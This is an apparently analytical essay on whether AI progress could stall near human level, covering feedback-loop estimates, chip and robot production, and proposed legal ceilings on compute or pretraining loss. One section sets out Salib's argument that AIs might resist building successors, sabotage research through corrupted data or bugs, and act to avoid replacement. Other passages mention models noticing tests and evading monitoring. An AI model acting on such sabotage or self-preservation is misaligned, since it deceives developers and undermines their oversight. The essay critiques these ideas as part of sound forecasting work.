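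A ceiling weakens some of this evidence. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use a figure of 1.2 that counts new abilities as well as lower costs. They say that including new abilities raises the estimate significantly. Those gains stop under a ceiling, so the right figure is lower, and a small reduction from 1.2 would bring it to 1. Tadepalli's figure suits a ceiling better because it mostly measures the cost of a fixed level of performance.

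If the ceiling were a limit on training compute, *r* might be lower still. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli cites, traced the sources of a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at any scale contributed only about 2.6. If only the second kind continued, *r* would be about 0.1, and each doubling would take hundreds of times as long as the last. That value of *r* is probably too low here, because the analysis covers training costs, and the cost of running models has fallen quickly since 2024. But the figures on running costs come from a few open models over a short period.

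Cunningham and colleagues test more directly whether AI progress is already accelerating. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after the company's models gained 16 points, a compound gain of 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising. In their basic model, AI contributes to research only by becoming more capable, so a hard ceiling would cut the feedback loop unless efficiency gains were used to run more copies.

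### Experiments on a fixed supply of chips

In the model, every chip runs copies, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If the number of copies grows a thousandfold on fixed hardware, each copy gets a thousandth as much computing power for its experiments. Tadepalli's estimate does not account for this problem.

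It is unclear how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers may be able to learn enough by extrapolating from small experiments. A ceiling could also ease the constraint, because experiments would not need to get bigger if nobody were training bigger models. The growing number of AI copies would still have to share the same chips.

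### Better chips and factories that build factories

The supply of chips could still grow under a ceiling on quality. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion by how much of the production of AI they involve. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate how likely each type would be to accelerate if regulation and other human obstacles did not interfere.

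| Type | What AI improves | Odds of acceleration | What a ceiling removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About 50% | Gains in ability |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | About 75% | Gains in ability, including those from training on better chips |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and chip production | About 90% | The same gains, but more robots can still build more robots |

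The odds rise down the table because each type adds another feedback loop, and this analysis sums the values of *r* across loops.

For chip design, Davidson and colleagues start with an *r* of about 5 for all the resources that go into hardware research. They reduce it to 3 because thinking is only part of the work, double it to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, and reduce it to 4 because the easy improvements will run out. A ceiling removes the reason for the doubling. If the last step still cuts *r* by a third, *r* ends at about 2. That is above 1, so this loop might keep accelerating even if the software loop did not.

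*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes Ray Solomonoff's 1985 toy model, which shows how an explosion could continue even if AI researchers get faster but no smarter. The researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. All the doublings together never take more than four years.

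Real chips have not followed that pattern. Each improvement has taken more labour and money than the last, and new factories take years to build. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The hardware loop may therefore be stronger than the software loop but start much more slowly.

Chip production depends least on research. If robots can do all the work of making robots and factories, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more, which already gives an *r* of about 1. Improving the robots raises *r*, while scarce raw materials lower it. The Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* argues for similar reasons that the case for a feedback loop is stronger in physical industry than in software.

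*The industrial explosion* describes how such growth might unfold in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and the paper estimates that output could grow about tenfold, with a factor of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run organisations and 2 from more people doing manual work. A ceiling casts most doubt on the factor of 3. AI managers no better than good human ones could triple output only if most organisations are now very badly run, or if giving every worker close attention would greatly raise output.

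In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. *The industrial explosion* argues that if AI did all the thinking, robots and their factories could double in number about once a year using existing physical technology. At that rate they would multiply a thousandfold in ten years. The last stage relies on machines that build things at a very small scale, and it is an open question whether human-level researchers could invent them.

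Companies would have a strong incentive to start replacing workers with robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. This does not show how quickly anyone could build such robots. A factory would still need land, power and materials, and the saving would shrink as robots became common.

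### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Growth has accelerated before without much change in human intelligence. Davidson and colleagues note that the human population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people produced more food and more ideas for producing food, which supported still more people. The acceleration ended in the twentieth century, largely because people chose to have smaller families. A company that runs AI copies has no such reason to stop adding more while an extra copy earns more than it costs.

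In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes explosive growth with minds fixed at human level. He imagines that scientists learn to make brain emulations before they can build human-level AI any other way. Employers scan a few unusually productive people and run huge numbers of copies. The emulations think much as their originals did, though many run far faster. Hanson expected their economy to double every month or so, compared with about every 15 years for the world economy today.

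An economy of emulations can manufacture workers as easily as machines. In a modern economy, the number of machines grows much faster than the number of people, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If machines account for a third of output in the standard formula, doubling them without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. If the number of workers doubles as well, output doubles. Growth then depends on how quickly the economy can copy its workers and machines, and it can continue without anyone becoming more intelligent. Wages would fall towards the cost of running an emulation.

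Emulating a human brain remains out of reach, while language models already do a good deal of expert work. The economic argument still holds, because it needs only workers that are cheap to copy. But Hanson could assume that an emulation would do any job its original could, and nobody can assume that about current AI. Any essential job that still needed a person would slow growth, just as Tadepalli's unautomated tasks slow research.

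Critics also doubt that the minds would stay at human level, since fast emulations might find a way beyond it, as Chalmers suggested. This is a good objection to Hanson's forecast, but a ceiling rules out that possibility by definition. His economy is therefore more relevant to this scenario than to the future he was trying to predict.

The predicted speed is the weakest part of the argument. Hanson based it partly on the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, which are very few cases to generalise from. An economy that doubled every month would also have to double its power stations, mines and chip factories every month, because copied workers still need computers to run on and equipment and materials to work with. The one-year estimate for robot factories is more cautious, but it also assumes that materials and permits keep up. An economy that doubled every year would still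 grow about fifteen times as fast as the present one.

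## Whether AI could stall near human level for technical reasons

For AI to stall near human level, some technical obstacle would have to stop progress altogether, and at about the level of human ability instead of far above it. Most of the obstacles that sceptics describe would only slow progress, and few of them have any connection with human ability.

### Learning from human examples

Training data is one obstacle that does have such a connection. Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, most of which people wrote. A model that learns by imitating people might never surpass them. Thorstad makes a related point about Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could improve quickly by absorbing something like the whole Library of Congress. He replies that humanity already has that library and that it has helped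 us only to a limited extent.

Predicting text is harder than imitating the people who wrote it, though. A mathematician may spend weeks finding the next line of a proof, and a model that could reliably predict that line would have to find it much faster. Text also records things that its writers could not have predicted, such as the results of experiments. The best possible predictor would therefore need far more knowledge than any writer has. It is unclear how much of this a real model learns, since it can also improve its predictions by picking up spelling, style and common phrases.

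Developers also no longer rely on imitation alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017, learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. It then won all 100 games against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The rules of Go determine who won, and a proof checker can similarly determine whether a mathematical proof is valid.

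### Work that is hard to check

The imitation limit is more plausible where no such check exists. When a model writes an essay or proposes a business strategy, the training signal usually comes from human judgment, or from another model trained to predict it. People can often recognise better work than they could produce, so this signal can still take a model somewhat past human skill. But once the judges can no longer tell which of two answers is better, their ratings no longer help the model improve.

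*Lossy self-improvement*, an early 2026 Interconnects essay by a language model researcher, suggests that the quality of AI writing has more or less levelled off because readers want conflicting things. It predicts that AI research will level off too, because AI agents are good at improving a single number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once.

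Some evidence suggests that progress depends on what developers can train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures of capability and found no acceleration on one, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch tentatively attributes this to recent reinforcement learning not having focused on such conditions.

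Most tests would also miss a stall in work that is hard to check. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained tasks with easily verified answers. In an ordinary job, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

This is the best argument for a partial ceiling, and it fits Epoch's finding that models were weak on judgment when given its own staff's work. But the signal in such fields often exists, though it is slow and expensive to get. Eventually a business strategy makes or loses money, and other scientists build on a research question or ignore it. Developers could train on those outcomes if they were willing to wait, and skills that models learn on checkable problems may carry over to these fields.

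### Harder ideas

Thorstad doubts an intelligence explosion mainly because good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for each billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation). By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, lasted from 1971 to 2014 even though the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, because companies put vastly more people and money into the research.

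The chip example is also evidence against a ceiling, since chips improved steadily for more than forty years. If AI research follows the same pattern, progress will stall only when developers can no longer increase their effort, and running copies of AI researchers gives them a new way to increase it. Thorstad also accepts that the problem may be mild for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people now know. He is arguing against growth through many orders of magnitude, and AI could go well past human level without growing that much.

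Thorstad also objects to the evidence for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that skill at designing AI keeps pace with intelligence. Chalmers had pointed out that a fairly small difference between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers. Both objections are fair, but they only weaken the case that progress will accelerate. AI can keep improving without the proportionality thesis, as it has while human engineers did most of the work.

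Thorstad's other evidence is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings and weather forecasts. Whether gains are linear depends heavily on the scale used to measure them. Under chess's Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A program that gained a steady 50 points a year would go from an even match with the world champion to outscoring the champion about ten to one in eight years. Linear progress of this kind took chess programs past every human player.

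### Data and hardware

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tried to work out which inputs would hold self-improvement back. He started from Bostrom's equation for the growth of intelligence:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is intelligence, *O* is the effort spent improving it, and *R* is "recalcitrance", or how strongly the system resists improvement. If *O* rises in proportion to *I* while *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows linearly.

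To find out how *R* behaves, Benthall considered an ideal predictor that begins with prior probabilities for various hypotheses and updates them as data arrive. It can become a better predictor in four ways:

- **Accuracy.** It can calculate its updates more exactly, until they are perfect.
- **Speed.** It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior.** It could start with better prior probabilities, but it has no intelligent way to choose them, because anything it learns from evidence counts as data.
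- **Data.** It can get more informative data, which has no fixed limit but has to come from the outside world.

Benthall concluded that a system cannot get far by rewriting itself and would need faster hardware and better data. This is a good argument against an explosion in a system that cannot get more hardware or data from outside. It applies less to AI companies, which can buy both. The limits on accuracy and speed are also unrelated to human ability, since a perfect calculation on modern hardware would be far beyond what any person could do.

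Algorithms do not yet seem close to those limits. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year. The estimates are very uncertain, and different assumptions could change some of them nearly tenfold. They include gains from better data as well as better algorithms, so they partly support Benthall's emphasis on data.

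Benthall did not think his argument was decisive. It applies best to fields such as medicine, where useful data may take years to collect. AI could stall there when the experiments ran out, but that point need not be near the ability of a human doctor.

### Losses at each step

*Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay, gives more practical reasons why self-improvement might fall short. It argues that AI is becoming central to AI research, but that each round of improvement will lose something to friction. One reason is that AI can automate only a narrow range of research. Another is that people struggle to use many agents at once. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some people can manage thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Company leaders also still decide which projects get the chips. The essay therefore predicts that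 progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found friction of this kind in an experiment. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the experiment, which used a public contest where entrants compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had spent roughly $2,500 worth of work on each 1 percent gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised record. The best, Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1.5 percent, and two older models made no real progress. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the AI ideas were usable, but many were unoriginal.

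METR's later study of Anthropic suggests the opposite. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

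So any friction in AI research has not yet cancelled the gains. Even if the essay is right about the longer run, it does not predict a ceiling. It says that AI could still become able to replace most remote workers, and linear progress would take AI past human level, only later.

### Would AI refuse to build its successor?

The law professor Peter Salib suggested a different reason for a plateau at human level. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons it threatens people. He allows that an AI's "fears" and "goals" may be metaphors, but his argument requires only that AI systems act as if they had them.

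Suppose a company trains an AI to make paper clips, and the AI learns to favour bending metal because bending earned it reward. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is faster and learns to favour that instead. It makes more paper clips, but by the first system's standards it wastes metal, and it is a stronger rival for the supply. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means learning a goal that merely accompanied success during training. In one experiment, an AI learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it gathered all the keys before opening the last chest.

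Salib's conclusion depends on three conditions. An AI must have reason to avoid building a stronger one, it must recognise this before it can solve the problem, and AIs must be able to resist improvement together. The second condition depends on the order in which AI becomes able to recognise the danger, improve AI, and align a successor (make sure it keeps its predecessor's goals). Of the six possible orders, Salib thinks the one listed here is by far the most likely, because nearly everyone can understand the danger, few people can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. AI would then stop at roughly human level until it worked out how to improve safely. In three of the other orders, it would improve itself as far as possible without pausing, but Salib argues that these are likely only if alignment is surprisingly easy, in which case people would probably solve it too.

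The argument is weaker against other ways of gaining power. An exact copy has the same goals as the original, so an AI could multiply without training anything new. Salib replies that a copy becomes a competitor if the goal refers to the AI itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", and that large groups often behave in ways their members never intended. That may be true of some systems, but OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on one mathematics problem with no sign that rivalry prevented it. Salib also concedes that running on faster hardware would be a fairly low-risk improvement, though building a chip factory would be hard to hide and much faster thinking might change an AI's goals. Better software tools are safer still, because they do not change the model. Even a complete refusal to build smarter successors would not prevent growth through copies, speed and tools, which are the main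 sources of growth that a ceiling on quality leaves open.

Developers can also order AIs to carry out the improvement, or do it themselves. Salib accepts that people might push AI to superhuman levels directly, and suggests that AIs could respond by sabotaging the research, for instance by corrupting data or adding bugs. A ceiling that depended on this would be a poor safeguard, because it would require AIs to deceive their developers successfully. Salib adds that AIs have reason to obstruct new models because developers tend to stop running the old ones. But if a replacement is coming anyway, a model does not save its goals by refusing to help, and might pass some of them on by helping.

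Salib predicted that progress would level off once AI reached the ability of an average person, "at least if AIs have their way". AI has since passed that level on many tasks, and OpenAI says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Either these models do not have the kind of goals Salib describes, or they have little influence over whether progress continues. His argument might still apply to later systems that act more independently.

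### How quickly AI passes people

A simple argument against a natural stop at human level is that the limits on human intelligence, such as skull size, the energy a body can spare for its brain, and the slow pace of evolution, do not apply to a data centre. Some tasks, such as spelling common words, have a maximum that people already reach, but most valuable work has no such maximum.

The time AI takes to cross the human range varies a great deal. A computer first played in a human chess tournament in 1967, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Go programs played at the level of strong amateurs by about 2010 and beat Lee Sedol in 2016. A defensible claim is that AI far surpasses professionals within several years of becoming able to compete with them, though not necessarily as soon as it can do a task at all. AI did this in chess and Go, but it is too early to tell whether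 it will in essay writing.

Software development is somewhere in the middle of this process. METR estimates the length of the longest programming tasks that a model can usually complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Lee reports that this length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a doubling about every five months. The 12-hour figure is very rough, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the collection.

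Progress on real work looks slower than progress on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines OpenAI's data on the length of research tasks that AI completes within the company. The length of tasks that AI could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. This is evidence that benchmarks exaggerate progress, but the tasks were still getting longer. AI might spend years near human level in a skill even if there is no ceiling.

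### What pretraining loss shows

In November 2026, OpenAI published an unusually direct record of its progress: the pretraining loss of its base models, which are the models before reinforcement learning. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −log *p*, and pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1.

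OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that they had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI says its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and it expects major new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

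The sudden change may be a one-off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and used computing power it already had. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, and automation to a smaller extent. If that is right, the loss might soon fall more slowly again. thezvi also questions the measurement in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noting that the sample is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, so it could affect the earlier slope, and therefore the factor of seven, but it does not explain a break in 2026.

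Even a perfect measurement of the loss would not show how close the ceiling is. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 covered about half the distance to it; if it is 0.70, about 70 percent. OpenAI expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor, but expects each small reduction to bring a larger increase in intelligence, so a flat loss curve would not prove that capability had stopped rising.

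Capability has risen while pretraining loss hardly changed. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The table gives the figures Kaplan compared for four OpenAI models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

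| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable. Someone judging by loss alone would have seen a near-plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which AI improved enormously.

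Fast progress is not good evidence against a future plateau either. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. In a standard S-shaped curve, the ceiling has little effect on early growth. A quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling still grows 90 percent as fast, in percentage terms, as it did at the start.

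### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures finished models, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning that pretraining loss leaves out. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best score on the index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and then kept roughly that pace. The blogger also wrote that progress sped up only once at each company, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic.

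The doubling that METR found at Anthropic may therefore owe less to AI doing the research and more to large-scale reinforcement learning, from which OpenAI had already gained a year earlier. If so, progress has come in steps from new methods, and it could slow down if the current method stops producing gains before anyone finds the next one. The index cannot show which explanation is right, because its trend is the same whether AI or human researchers produced the gains.

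The size of a point on the index also depends on a statistical model, much as it does for IQ, so ten points at the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as ten points lower down. Progress could therefore be speeding up or slowing down even if the index rises in a straight line. The index does show that AI was still improving on benchmarks as a whole in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 set the record.

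A stall in particular skills would be easier to miss. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Epoch's index with Anthropic's version and guesses that mathematics drives more of the recent progress at the top of Epoch's index, while Anthropic's includes more coding and long tasks. If so, progress in mathematics alone could keep Epoch's index rising while other skills stalled.

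## Holding AI below a limit by law or agreement

No technical obstacle had stopped AI from improving by the end of 2026, so a ceiling near human level would probably have to come from governments. Such a law has to set a limit on something inspectors can measure, such as training compute or a test score. Someone outside the company has to be able to check compliance. The limit also has to keep working as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. Most proposals settle only one or two of these points.

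### What the main proposals would forbid

The best-known proposal, and the vaguest, is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement includes no test or numerical limit and names no one to check compliance. People who disagree about those details could sign it, but a company could not use it to tell whether its next model would be legal.

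In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that is closer to a usable rule. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would set penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It would also create a federal agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Their one-page summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. But their press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

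The Sanders bill's effect on human-level AI depends on whether it bans AI that matches people or only AI that exceeds them. If matching people is enough, human-level AI would be illegal, and a prosecutor could argue that Claude Fable 5.2 already breaks the law. If AI has to exceed people, human-level AI would be legal and the limit would be just above it. The distinction may never matter in practice, since Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

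In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would allow a chess program, which is highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions, which is general but not autonomous. Because this combination is difficult to measure, he also proposes hard caps of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it.

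The cap on running speed is unusual because it limits how fast a finished system can think, which a limit on training does not. But the cap is loose. If one copy of a human-level AI needs 10^14 FLOP per second, as Karnofsky assumed, a single system could legally do as much computation as a million copies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require supervision of those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them. The treaty would also restrict research into better AI methods, which the other proposals mostly leave alone.

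OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the newest proposal on 30 November 2026. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes adjustable limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. According to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and think every leading laboratory should promise the same. They gave no figure for the limits and no penalty for breaking them. Their first limit would lie above human level, so the proposal would allow superintelligence in stages.

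| Proposal | What it limits | Where the line is | Status of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | No figure | Legal |
| Sanders and Casar | Development and use of superintelligence | At or just above human ability | Depends on the wording |
| Aguirre | Training compute, running speed and the combination of abilities | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP per second | Legal unless highly autonomous |
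| MIRI | Training compute, chips and research | 10^24 FLOP | New models legal only if they need less training than that |
| OpenAI | How far AI exceeds people | No figure, but above human level | Legal |

### Limits on training compute

Training compute is the easiest quantity to police. Large data centres are hard to hide, few companies make the chips, and developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it. An inspector could therefore block a dangerous model before it is trained, provided that compute is a good guide to how dangerous a model will be.

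In December 2026, Anthropic gave a strong reason to doubt that training compute is a reliable measure of capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that, according to company co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models took much less, and some advanced the state of the art. McCandlish credited better algorithms for many of the recent gains.

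Anthropic had supported 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for regulation in SB 53, California's safety law for large AI developers, but that threshold misses most of Anthropic's own models from 2026. Since June the company has recommended 10^25 FLOP instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

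The disclosure counts even more against Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, which would have allowed every one of those models and training runs more than ten times as large. If the cap is meant to hold AI near human level, it is already too high. MIRI's limit would have stopped any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. That may be nearly all of them, though Anthropic has not published exact figures.

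When a model needs less compute, more organisations can also train it. At a realistic 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips need about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 FLOP. A model that needs only 10^25 takes the same time on 1,000 chips, and far more organisations own 1,000 chips than 10,000. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) raised this as a problem for Plan A, a proposal under which researchers could safely publish new algorithms because governments would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. A reply on the forum cautioned that McCandlish said "most" models, so the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

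### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a replacement for the current practice of reading the reasoning that models write down. A perplexity limit would account for better algorithms, because perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, which falls whether the improvement comes from more chips or better methods. Developers could also use perplexity as a warning before anyone has devised a test for the next new ability.

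Kaplan, who holds the equivalent post at Anthropic, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. By his figures for OpenAI's models, an industry agreement never to let loss fall below 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed the more capable o3, at 0.902. A limit strict enough to stop o3 would have had to be very close to the loss of GPT-4o, a far weaker model.

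Anthropic's models show the same pattern. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but enforcing a ceiling requires evidence that a model is below the limit, which a high loss does not provide.

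Stopping GPT-4.5 could still be justified. Its low loss made it a better starting point for reinforcement learning, so it might have become more capable than o3 with the same further training. Loss measures something like potential, which a cautious regulator might want to limit as well as current capability. Pachocki also listed the neglect of later training among his measure's weaknesses and never suggested using the measure alone. Kaplan's figures are therefore evidence against limiting loss alone, but much weaker evidence against using loss as one of several warning signs.

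A limit on pretraining could make AI less safe. Companies would have more reason to start from a weaker base model and push it further with reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour provide tentative evidence of this effect. In its latest generation, models with larger-scale pretraining had lower (better) scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that the larger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested, so part of the difference may come from behaving well because they noticed the test. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's objections, that laboratories could use the delay to find better ways to train. Capability could then jump as soon as the limit rose.

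Regulators would also struggle to compare loss between different companies' models. Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one company divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. A minimum loss of 0.90 would prohibit the first model and permit the second.

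Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by thezvi, suggests measuring loss per byte, which would remove that difference. Everyone would still need to use the same test text. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model only because OpenAI had given it access to OpenAI's test set and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. A company that wanted to stay within the limit could also make its base model look worse than it is, for instance by leaving code out of pretraining and training the model on it later.

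Kaplan would instead combine a capability score for the finished model with direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors who work inside the laboratories. These come much closer to measuring what a ceiling is supposed to limit. But while an inspector can count chips before a training run and read the loss during it, these tests of the model have to wait until it is finished, and by then a thief could steal it or its owner could refuse to give it up. Earlier measurements give less information about what the model can do, which is a good reason to use several.

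### How better algorithms erode a limit

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor *g* every year. A model that takes *C* FLOP to train today will fit under a limit of *L* after

ln(*C*/*L*) / ln *g* years.

Epoch AI estimates that *g* is several-fold, though the estimate is very uncertain. The table starts from a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train and shows when the compute needed to train it would fall to 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit, and to 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's proposed supervision would begin.

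| Fall in compute each year | Until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.09-fold | 53 years | 106 years |

Sixteen H100 chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. At the faster rates, a small company could therefore train the equivalent of a 2026 Claude model within a decade, on equipment that would not have to be registered under MIRI's treaty.

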